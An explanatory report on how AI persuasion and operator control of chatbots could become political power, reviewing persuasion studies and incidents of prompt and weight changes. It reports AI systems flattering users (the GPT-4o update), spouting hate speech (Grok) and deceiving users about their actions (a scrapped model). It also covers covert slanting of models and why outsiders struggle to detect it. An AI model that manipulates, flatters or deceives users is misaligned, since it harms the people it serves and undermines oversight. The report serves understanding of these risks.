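# Persuasion, propaganda and information control as fast routes from AI capability to political power

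## How information could turn into political power, and how the effect is measured

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) ask how someone with a lead in AI could turn it into political power. Many of the possible routes would probably take years, because robots need factories, weapons need testing and crews, and a ministry needs new laws and staff before AI can run much of it. Communication may be faster, because a company that changes the software behind a chatbot or a social media feed can change what its users read on the same day. If what people read affects how they vote, whom they obey or what they put up with, a lead in AI might become political power within months.

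Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the idea its best-known form in a social media post of 25 October 2023, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. He expected AI "to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and thought this might lead to some very strange outcomes. The forecast is alarming because a system that cannot yet run a factory or command a military unit might still persuade the people who do to act for it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) counts this among the classic AI risk scenarios.

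Altman later described a version that nobody intends. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), a Conversations with Tyler interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he imagined the whole world talking to one model that learns from those conversations and "subtly convinces you of something". Cowen answered that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade.

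Decades of research support Cowen's reply. *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence by DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), describes two studies from the 1940s and 1950s that followed voters through American presidential campaigns. After months of political messages, most of these voters held their original views more firmly, and very few changed party. More recently, Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on American campaigns and found an average effect of zero on candidate choice. They then ran nine more experiments, which also averaged zero. Effects appeared in only two situations. In one, a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the campaign spent heavily on finding persuadable voters. In the other, campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the result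 immediately, but the effect later faded.

These experiments test the effect of one more leaflet, call or visit added to everything else voters hear. They are much weaker evidence about a country where one source supplies most of what people hear, which is closer to what Altman described. They also don't cover the AI systems that now outperform professional persuaders in experiments. Linch (2026) accepts those results in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, but still places AI's overall persuasive ability between that of the median person and that of the median professional, because AI's visible influence on the world looks much smaller than the experiments would suggest.

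### Channels and targets

Some of this literature uses "persuasion" broadly, and the rest uses it narrowly. Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, adopts the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication, where that person keeps some measure of freedom. DellaVigna and Gentzkow count any message, successful or not, from a sender with at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour, but they exclude payment and coercion. Altman's accidental scenario does not meet O'Keefe's definition because nobody intends it. The broader sense is therefore more useful for questions of power. In that sense, persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them, on purpose or not. It excludes bribes and threats, although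 rulers commonly use them alongside persuasion.

Propaganda is organised, one-sided communication meant to serve a political actor, and it need not be false. *What is Propaganda?*, a University of Illinois page, collects definitions from several decades of scholarship, which centre on a deliberate attempt to steer attitudes and behaviour. In *What is propaganda*, O'Donnell and Jowett (2018) discuss John Ford's wartime film *The Battle of Midway*. Ford filmed the actual battle, and audiences knew who had made the film, but he added scenes of an American family at home to imply that the attack was on every American. O'Donnell and Jowett class the film as "white" propaganda, which is truthful and has a known source. A government could also use AI to produce propaganda of this kind, without faking anything.

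Information control means deciding what people can see, say or find, by ranking, blocking, owning or flooding the channels they use. It can work without any individual message convincing anyone. For example, fewer people will learn of a scandal if a search engine puts it on the fifth page of results. Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion has so far failed outside studies, but sets aside the case of an AI that controls a platform's recommendations, so the argument does not apply to information control.

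An actor can aim any of these at votes, elites or public acquiescence. Elections count large numbers of votes equally, on a date known in advance. Elites are the people whose cooperation a ruler needs (officers, officials, judges, party leaders and media owners). Only a few hundred of them may matter in a given crisis, and the outcome depends on whether they carry out orders, whatever they privately think. Public acquiescence means that the public goes along with a seizure or abuse of power, whether or not it approves. A ruler who seeks acquiescence does not have to win an argument, because people who detest a takeover may still stay at home if they expect everyone else to.

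### The conversion chain

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure what happens once someone is already reading or talking. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that this is only half of the process. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they separate receiving a message from accepting it. Adding the passage of time and the presence of opponents gives a longer chain, which describes the conversion of a technical capability into a political result:

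People moved = population × share reached × share engaged × persuasive effect × share of the effect that survives to the decision − people whom rivals win back

The population is everyone whose choice counts towards the result, such as all adults in a referendum or perhaps a few hundred officers in a coup. The share reached is the fraction of them whom the message or software change can get to. The share engaged is the fraction of those reached who pay attention or reply. The persuasive effect is the average difference the message makes to the opinions or behaviour of people who engage. It has to be the effect under real conditions, which may be far smaller than the effect in a paid survey. The survival term allows for decay, the fading of an effect after contact ends. Decay matters more for an election that may come months after a conversation than for a coup in which a colonel may have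 to choose a side within an hour.

The calculation by Chen and colleagues shows how the terms work together. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 went on to write at least two messages, a little under 0.9%. In their survey experiment, a conversation or a video raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and by about 5 points some five weeks later, so roughly 38% of the effect survived. They then supposed that the advertisement reached 130 million Americans, about half of all adults. In the terms of the chain, before any rival replies:

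260 million × 0.5 × 0.0088 × 0.13 × 0.385 ≈ 57,000 people

Low engagement is the main limit. Even if the chatbot permanently persuaded everyone who talked to it, the total would rise only to about 1.1 million people, under half of one percent of American adults. Raising engagement from 0.9% to 9% would multiply the result by ten, which is at least conceivable. To get the same increase from better arguments, half of the people who talked to the chatbot would have to remain persuaded five weeks later, compared with about one in twenty in the experiment.

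The psychologist William McGuire made the same point with a list of twelve steps that run from exposure, through attention, understanding and memory, to action and habit. Each step depends on all the earlier ones, and The Communication Initiative's summary, *Information-Processing Paradigm*, compares a campaign to a chain that is no stronger than its weakest link. But if the success rates of the steps are all below one, their product is lower than even the lowest rate, and a single rate near zero makes the product near zero however well the other steps go.

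The figure of 57,000 also rests on the generous assumption that the chatbot's full survey effect would survive in real life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey effect would survive for online video advertisements. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they applied the lowest estimate to the human-made video and no discount to the chatbot. If 14% of the chatbot's effect survived, the figure would fall to about 8,000 people. The experts were judging advertisements rather than conversations, so 14% may be the wrong number. Some discount is surely right, though, because Chen and colleagues found signs that participants on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, engaged more willingly than people who came through the advertisement.

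That difference shows a limit of the formula, which treats its terms as independent. In practice, people who choose to talk to a political chatbot differ from those who scroll past, and an actor who buys more reach may get less attentive readers. The formula is useful for finding which term limits a plan, but it is a poor way to forecast the total.

The rivals' effect is subtracted because they too can turn information into political power. If two parties use equally good chatbots on equally large audiences, each may move many people while the balance hardly changes. But the effects may not cancel out. Druckman cites experiments in which people who heard both sides thought harder and chose the argument that seemed stronger, so a better persuader might keep an advantage. Information control can reduce the rivals' effect more directly than persuasion can. An actor who blocks or buries rivals'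 messages cuts their reach, and even a weak message gains when no reply gets through.

### Three ways to state an effect

The simplest measure of persuasion is the percentage-point difference from a control group, a set of people who go through the same procedure without the persuasive message. Suppose 2,000 people are randomly split into two equal groups, one talking to a chatbot that argues for a bridge toll and the other talking to it about gardening. If 46% of the first group and 40% of the second then support the toll, the persuasive effect is 6 percentage points. The control group is needed because something else, such as a news story about the bridge, might have changed opinions in both groups in the meantime. The effect is a net figure, so 60 more supporters per thousand could mean that the chatbot persuaded 60 people, or that it persuaded 90 and put off 30 others who would have supported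 the toll.

Many studies measure opinions on a scale rather than with a yes-or-no question, and they often report effects in standard deviations, which describe how widely answers spread around their average. Suppose answers about the toll on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, and the chatbot raises the average from 50 to 55. The effect is 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2 standard deviations. A study with a seven-point scale, a standard deviation of 1.5 and a shift of 0.3 points would also report 0.2, so readers can compare the two. A drawback is that the same five-point shift would count as 0.5 in a group whose answers had a standard deviation of only 10.

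DellaVigna and Gentzkow prefer the persuasion rate, the share of people who change their behaviour among those who received the message and were not already convinced. Their formula, in percent, is

f = 100 × (yT − yC) ÷ (eT − eC) × 1 ÷ (1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the persuader wants, eT and eC are the shares of each group who received the message, and y0 is the share who would have done it without any message. The formula assumes that a message converts a fixed fraction of the unconvinced people who receive it. The share of a group who act is then y0 + that fraction × the share exposed × (1 − y0). Subtracting the control group's equation from the treatment group's and rearranging gives the rate f. In the bridge example, everyone in the treatment group talked about the toll, nobody in the control group did, and 60% were unconvinced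 beforehand, so f = 100 × 0.06 ÷ 1 ÷ 0.6 = 10%.

The persuasion rate can be much larger than the raw shift. In a hypothetical example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a mailing that urges people to vote raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the treatment group received the mailing, and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. In real elections, access to the Fox News channel raised the Republican share of the 2000 American presidential vote by about 0.4 points, and access to the independent Russian station NTV moved the 1999 parliamentary vote by 2.2 points. Once DellaVigna and Gentzkow adjust for how many people were exposed, the persuasion rates are similar, at 11.6% and 10.2%.

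A persuasion rate therefore measures how strongly a message affects the people it reaches, and by design leaves out reach and engagement. Those two factors matter most for power, so a high rate alone is weak evidence of political influence. Jun and Lee's *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* defines the causal persuasion rate as the probability that someone would act if they received the message, given that they would not have acted without it, and shows that the common measure often overstates this rate.

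### Why a shift in attitude is not a count of votes

The same average shift in opinion can change very different numbers of votes. Suppose a chatbot raises average support for a candidate by five points on a 0–100 scale in two towns, and people vote for the candidate if they score above 50. In one town everybody moves from 20 to 25, and no vote changes. In the other, nine people in ten do not move and one in ten goes from 30 to 80, which changes 10% of the votes. Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by also counting how many people support a policy at all. But their "votes" are still people who came to favour cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants, and someone can change their mind about that and vote as before. Opinions about politicians are also harder to shift than opinions about policies, according to research that Druckman reviews.

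A changed opinion may not produce action. Druckman describes two experiments on climate change. Messages about threats to health and food increased support for clean energy, but similar messages made people less likely to join a climate group. One explanation is that talk of losses also reminds people how little time and money they have.

The most direct evidence on AI comes from Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They assigned 14,779 British adults to talk either about a neutral topic or with an AI model that urged them to sign one of eight real petitions. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised signing substantially, but the versions that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect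 on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in a second study. With so few data points, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. The weak link between the two effects is more believable because packing a conversation with facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for getting signatures.

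Hackenburg and colleagues also found, in an exploratory analysis, that opinions shifted mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. An actor with many passive sympathisers could therefore gain a good deal without changing any minds, and a study that measured only attitudes would not detect this gain. But signing takes little effort, and the study does not establish whether ten minutes with a chatbot would get the same people to vote or an officer to refuse an order.

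## How quickly a software change reaches millions of people

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok run on their makers' servers, so users install nothing when the software changes. When someone sends a message, the server combines it with the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator writes and users normally do not see. The server may also add web pages or posts it has just looked up. The model then generates a reply from all this text using its weights, the numbers set during training. If the operator changes the prompt, the sources or the weights, the change affects the next reply every user gets. Among people who already use an assistant, the share reached in the conversion chain can therefore go from zero to nearly one within a day or two.

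### How many people the main assistants reach

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, up from 900 million in February, according to the OpenAI figures in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, had passed 1 billion monthly users by July, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. These counts overlap because many people use more than one assistant, and Google's are monthly while OpenAI's are weekly.

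If 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT at least once a week, then at least a seventh of them, or about 170 million, use it on an average day. The number is probably much higher because some people use it every day. So a change that OpenAI made for everyone and withdrew after 24 hours would reach more people than the advertisement to 130 million Americans that Chen and colleagues imagined, though ChatGPT's users would be spread across the world.

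About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to the Pew Research Center survey cited by McQue (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. That is about a fifth of American adults, or some 55 million people. Unlike the people who saw the advertisement that Chen and colleagues ran, they arrive with a question of their own. Pew's figure covers every kind of information, so the number who ask about politics must be smaller.

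Personal agents, which act for a user through email, calendars and other accounts, are only beginning to spread. Meta offers its agent, Muse, for free, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has promoted it as a peer of Instagram and WhatsApp, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). OpenAI's agents, called Dots, come only with paid plans, which roughly limits their use to the 100 million or so people who pay for ChatGPT. Altman expects to offer a mass-market product "for billions of people someday", Newsroom America reports. Agents could extend an operator's reach in a way that chatbots do not, because a Dot can act before its user asks for anything and can draft messages to people who have never used one.

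### Editing the system prompt

A system prompt is ordinary text, so an edit takes effect almost at once, and one person may be enough to make it. In February 2025, users of the social network X noticed a new line in the system prompt that xAI, which Elon Musk owns, publishes for its chatbot Grok. The line instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that xAI reverted it as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

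Three months later it happened again. According to xAI, someone made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok then began to discuss "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the behaviour the same day. It stopped within a few hours, and many of the replies were deleted, but xAI took more than a day to explain. The company said the change had bypassed its review process for prompt edits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It promised to publish its prompts on GitHub (a website where programmers share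 code), review edits more strictly and keep a monitoring team on duty day and night, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

These measures did not prevent a worse failure in July. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that fed instructions to Grok on X, and the update brought back old instructions. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's staff noticed the next morning, and the company disabled the chatbot's replies after the update had been live for 16 hours. Engineers tested the instructions separately and traced the behaviour to three of them, which told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to be engaging. Matching the tone led Grok to produce more hate speech in threads that were already full of it. xAI published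 this explanation three days later, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces it.

The incidents of May and July also show that a prompt can be a clumsy political tool. In May, an instruction about one topic affected conversations about baseball, and in July, an instruction about tone led to Nazi slogans that xAI says it did not want.

Musk's deliberate changes worked better. When Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, a favourite theme of his, according to the American radio programme Here & Now (2025). To test how far such changes went, New York Times reporters put 41 political questions, written by the survey organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the different system prompts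 xAI had used over time. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Grok declined to answer under the prompt of 16 May. Under a prompt of 6 July that asked for "politically incorrect" answers, it named the left.

By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (FlowingData, 2025). A business version of Grok without these editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, so the prompts are the most likely cause of the slant. These results suggest that an owner can shift a chatbot's politics within days but can't easily control the direction of every answer.

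### Releasing new model weights

Changing the weights is slower and involves more people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Staff fine-tune the model on examples of ideal responses, then use reinforcement learning to make it more likely to produce responses that score well on a set of reward signals. The model then goes through automated tests, hands-on testing by experts, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI had released five major updates of this kind since May 2024, roughly one every two or three months.

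OpenAI's April 2025 update went through all these stages and still made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and users in the trial liked the new version, so it released the update.

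The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched the reactions over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, so the update probably affected a large part of them for three days or more. OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

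OpenAI approved a change in how its model treated people because none of its many tests measured that change. Nobody intended the flattery, but a deliberate political slant could get through in the same way, perhaps more easily if the person responsible for the tests wanted it to. OpenAI has since promised to let behavioural problems block a launch, and there is some evidence that they now can. Newsroom America reports that in September 2026 the company scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done.

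### Changing sources and default settings

Assistants increasingly search the web or a social network before they answer, so an operator can also change a reply by changing what the assistant finds. In the clearest case, which seems to have been unintentional, users discovered in July 2025 that the newly released Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts when they asked about contentious subjects. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited his stance.

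Nothing in the system prompt told Grok 4 to search for Musk's views. Willison thought the model probably used them as a guide because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI later gave a similar explanation. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported the searches on 11 July, and by 15 July xAI had added an instruction to reason independently of the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. Outsiders could follow the episode because Grok displayed its searches and xAI published the new prompt.

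None of these incidents shows how long a deliberate change to an assistant's sources would take. Such a change is technically similar to a prompt edit, because an engineer can change which sites the assistant searches, or how it weighs them, on the company's own servers. Changes to the ranking of feeds and search results work in much the same way. A change of sources would probably be harder to notice than an edit to a prompt that outsiders can read, because users can check the sources an assistant cites but have no list of the ones it left out.

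A default is a setting that applies unless someone changes it. Most changes to defaults are visible. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December 2026 that Dots were now "enabled by default" on ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations. This single decision by the supplier made an agent available to those organisations' staff unless someone turned it off.

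Other defaults are invisible to users. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that weakened the model's answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. The company expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The model's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, displayed a notice and switched the user to a less powerful model. Critics objected within hours, after finding a paragraph about the hidden safeguard in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic discloses its safety testing. Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the safeguard visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The safeguard was company policy rather than one employee's decision, and Anthropic had disclosed it. If it had not, users who got a mediocre answer would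 have had little reason to suspect that the company had weakened it deliberately.

### When every side uses the same few models

Besides shaping what ordinary users read, operators supply the models that campaigns, lobbyists and charities use to persuade others. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) argues that persuasive AI could concentrate power in two ways. The best systems may go to whoever has the most money. Even if every campaign has equal access, suppliers could gain power because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

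Suppose two campaigns in a referendum use the same model, and it is much better than any alternative. If the supplier lets the model argue for one side only, the other side has to rely on human volunteers or a weaker model. The supplier could also weaken the model for one side without saying so, for example by limiting the length and speed of its messages. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at a human pace, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points, from roughly 14. The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 shows that a supplier can weaken a model for selected requests without the user knowing.

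A supplier gains little from excluding one side if a rival company's model is nearly as good and will argue for that side, or if the excluded campaign can download a good model and run it on its own computers. The supplier's leverage is roughly the gap between the best model and the best one the excluded campaign can still get. That leverage would therefore grow if one company pulled far ahead, or if all the leading companies refused to argue for the same positions.

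A government could also use this leverage, but one that does not run an assistant itself has to act through a company. It must find executives who will agree or a legal power to compel them, which may take much longer than the edit and means more people know about the plan.

### How outsiders notice a change, and whether it matters

Outsiders noticed Grok's failures quickly because its replies on X are public, the replies were shocking or absurdly off-topic, and anyone could read at least some of its instructions. These conditions do not apply to every assistant. The GPT-4o update changed how the chatbot talked in so many conversations that users could hardly miss it. A slant that affected only answers about one tax proposal, in private chats, would be much harder to see. Each user would read one answer, with no earlier version to compare it with, and chatbots vary their wording from one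 attempt to the next even when nothing has changed.

To find such a slant, outsiders need to ask an assistant the same questions repeatedly over time. The New York Times could reconstruct Grok's past behaviour because it had the old prompts and could run the model with them. Its results were out by early September 2025, about eight weeks after the last big shift it measured, which would have been too late for a two-month election campaign. Users had complained earlier, and on 8 July Fortune (2025) was already reporting that a new instruction to assume bias in the media had tilted Grok to the right. Those complaints would have been much harder to confirm if the prompt had not been published.

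Some changes may also have gone unexplained. In April 2025, tests found that Grok no longer repeated its earlier claims that Musk and Trump were major sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggests that xAI may have fine-tuned the model on its servers or adjusted the probabilities of its outputs. Routine retraining could have had the same effect by accident, so the episode is weak evidence of intent. It does show that a company can publish its prompt and still have ways to steer the chatbot that the public can't see. Because we know only about the incidents that somebody caught, we can't tell what share of changes go unnoticed.

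Staff are another check. Trainers and testers work on new weights, and any of them might object or talk to a journalist, while a prompt edit may involve only the person who makes it. In the cases above, though, the changes came to light through users, reporters and a company's own documents rather than leaks.

Users who dislike a change can leave, but that takes time. ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% about a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, according to Apptopia data in Fortune (2026). ChatGPT's total audience grew greatly over the same period, so much of this shift probably came from new users choosing a rival rather than existing users leaving. The figures show that people will use a competing assistant, but they are little evidence of how many would abandon one because of its politics, or whether they would do so in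 the weeks before a vote.

Companies also do not always reverse a change once it is exposed. OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew changes that embarrassed them, and xAI undid the ones it called unauthorised or mistaken. But on 15 July 2025, a week after Grok praised Hitler, xAI restored a prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers. An owner can keep a slant that everyone has noticed as long as enough users stay. To keep it secret, the owner has to limit it to small changes on a few topics, which most users will never ask about.

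## Persuasion by AI in conversation

Control over an assistant has little political value if talking to it does not change what people think. Researchers have measured its effect on people's views mostly in experiments on overt persuasion, in which the AI openly argues for a position. In the usual design, paid participants from a website such as Prolific rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat with an AI model instructed to argue for one side, and rate their agreement again. The control group chats about something unrelated.

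### How far one conversation moves opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran the largest set of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants had to send only two messages to earn their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Across all the models and methods, opinions moved 9.4 points towards the AI's side on average, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with it. Reading a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and talking to GPT-4o moved them by about 3 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, did not find a clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, so the gain from conversation may depend on the model and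 its instructions.

Changing which candidate people prefer is a harder test of AI persuasion than changing their views on policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly gave each a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the bots to be positive, respectful and fact-based, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* The two groups ended up 2.9 points apart on a 0–100 scale of preference between the candidates. The same design produced gaps of about 10 points before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people).

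These gaps compare people who talked to a bot arguing for one side with people who talked to a bot arguing for the other. If the two bots were equally persuasive, each moved people by only about half the gap. In the United States, the movement came mainly from people who opposed the bot's candidate. Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris bot moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump bot moved a little over two points towards him, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

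The American gap was probably smaller because voters already knew a lot about Trump and Harris. Another experiment by Lin and colleagues, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, fits this explanation. Among 193 people without an extreme view on the measure, those whose bot argued for a yes vote ended 22.7 points above those whose bot argued for a no vote. Compared with a control group, the bots also moved 99 strong opponents by 14.8 points and 209 strong supporters by 5.6 points. The samples are small, but the results suggest that AI persuasion would be most useful in referendums on unfamiliar subjects or for little-known candidates.

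The conversations changed how people said they would vote as well as which candidate they preferred. In the United States, the share of people who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 points higher after a pro-Harris conversation than after a pro-Trump one. The equivalent gap for each main candidate was 8 to 10 points in Canada and 11 to 13 points in the Polish run-off. The American bots also made supporters of the candidate they promoted say they were slightly more likely to vote, but did not make the opponent's supporters say they were less likely to. These are all survey answers given minutes after a conversation, and nobody checked them against real ballots.

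### Comparison with campaign advertisements

David Rand, one of the researchers behind the voter experiments, told Scientific American that the American effect was not huge but was substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign adverts. His comparison relies on separate studies with different participants and methods, so a fairer test would include both kinds of persuasion in one experiment. Chen, Kalla and colleagues did this in a survey experiment published in 2025, and found that a conversation with an older model, Claude 3.5, persuaded people about as well as a video.

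Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, revised that finding. In August 2025 they showed some of their 12,988 participants a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds and had others talk to a chatbot from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI. The chatbots raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay cheaper college tuition by 20.3 points, and the video raised it by 13.5. The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker, because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead used the effect of a similar video from the 2025 study, 9.7 points, which they adjusted to 5.9 points to match the new sample. The chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, more than either figure.

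A second experiment, in November 2025, tested four newer models on 6,157 people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive, at 18.7 points, and Grok 4 the least, at 11.8, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between. These figures look larger than those of other studies partly because Chen and colleagues counted the share of people who supported a policy at all, instead of averaging ratings on a 0–100 scale. The chatbots also had more time to persuade people, since the 614 words a chatbot wrote in a typical conversation in the August experiment take much longer to read than the video takes to watch. A campaign would have to find people willing to spend that extra time.

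### AI against expert human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues slowed an AI down to human speed as part of a larger set of 2026 experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. The 6,923 participants had 18,978 live text conversations, each with either an AI or a human persuader, and were not told which. Three of the four experiments concerned ten British policy proposals, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters among them also earned bonuses averaging at least £8.50 per conversation. The table shows each group's effect on opinions, relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

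| Persuaders | Selection and preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 Prolific workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 past conversations, who had the issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Selected amateurs | 87 of the best performers among 1,154 people in a four-round tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 finalists and semi-finalists of major competitions, including four world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
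| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters after eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to argue with information | about 14 |

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, because averages could hide a few exceptional individuals. The best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

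The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and read the AI's instructions. They could also see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point in the conversation. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their average persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

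The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the measured gap between it and the coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of under two points either way. Much of its advantage comes from how much it can write, since it showed no sign of arguing better than a champion debater at equal length.

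The rules of the experiment also held the humans back. To prevent anyone from using text from another AI, they could not copy and paste, or type while they waited for a reply. Campaign workers who can paste in prepared paragraphs might narrow the gap. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and friends or trusted local figures may do better than any of the groups in the table.

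In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice, so the result is only weak evidence about large or regular donations.

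### Why the number of claims matters

The best-supported explanation for AI's success is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims it makes per conversation. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight instructions on how to persuade. An instruction to offer facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the plain instruction. One was recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and the other was deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing experiences. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

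In the contest with human experts, the AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. For both humans and AI, the average number of claims in a group of conversations closely predicted that group's persuasive effect. After accounting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no detectable difference between human and AI persuaders. Participants rated the slowed-down AI much lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only somewhat lower on how well it had understood them.

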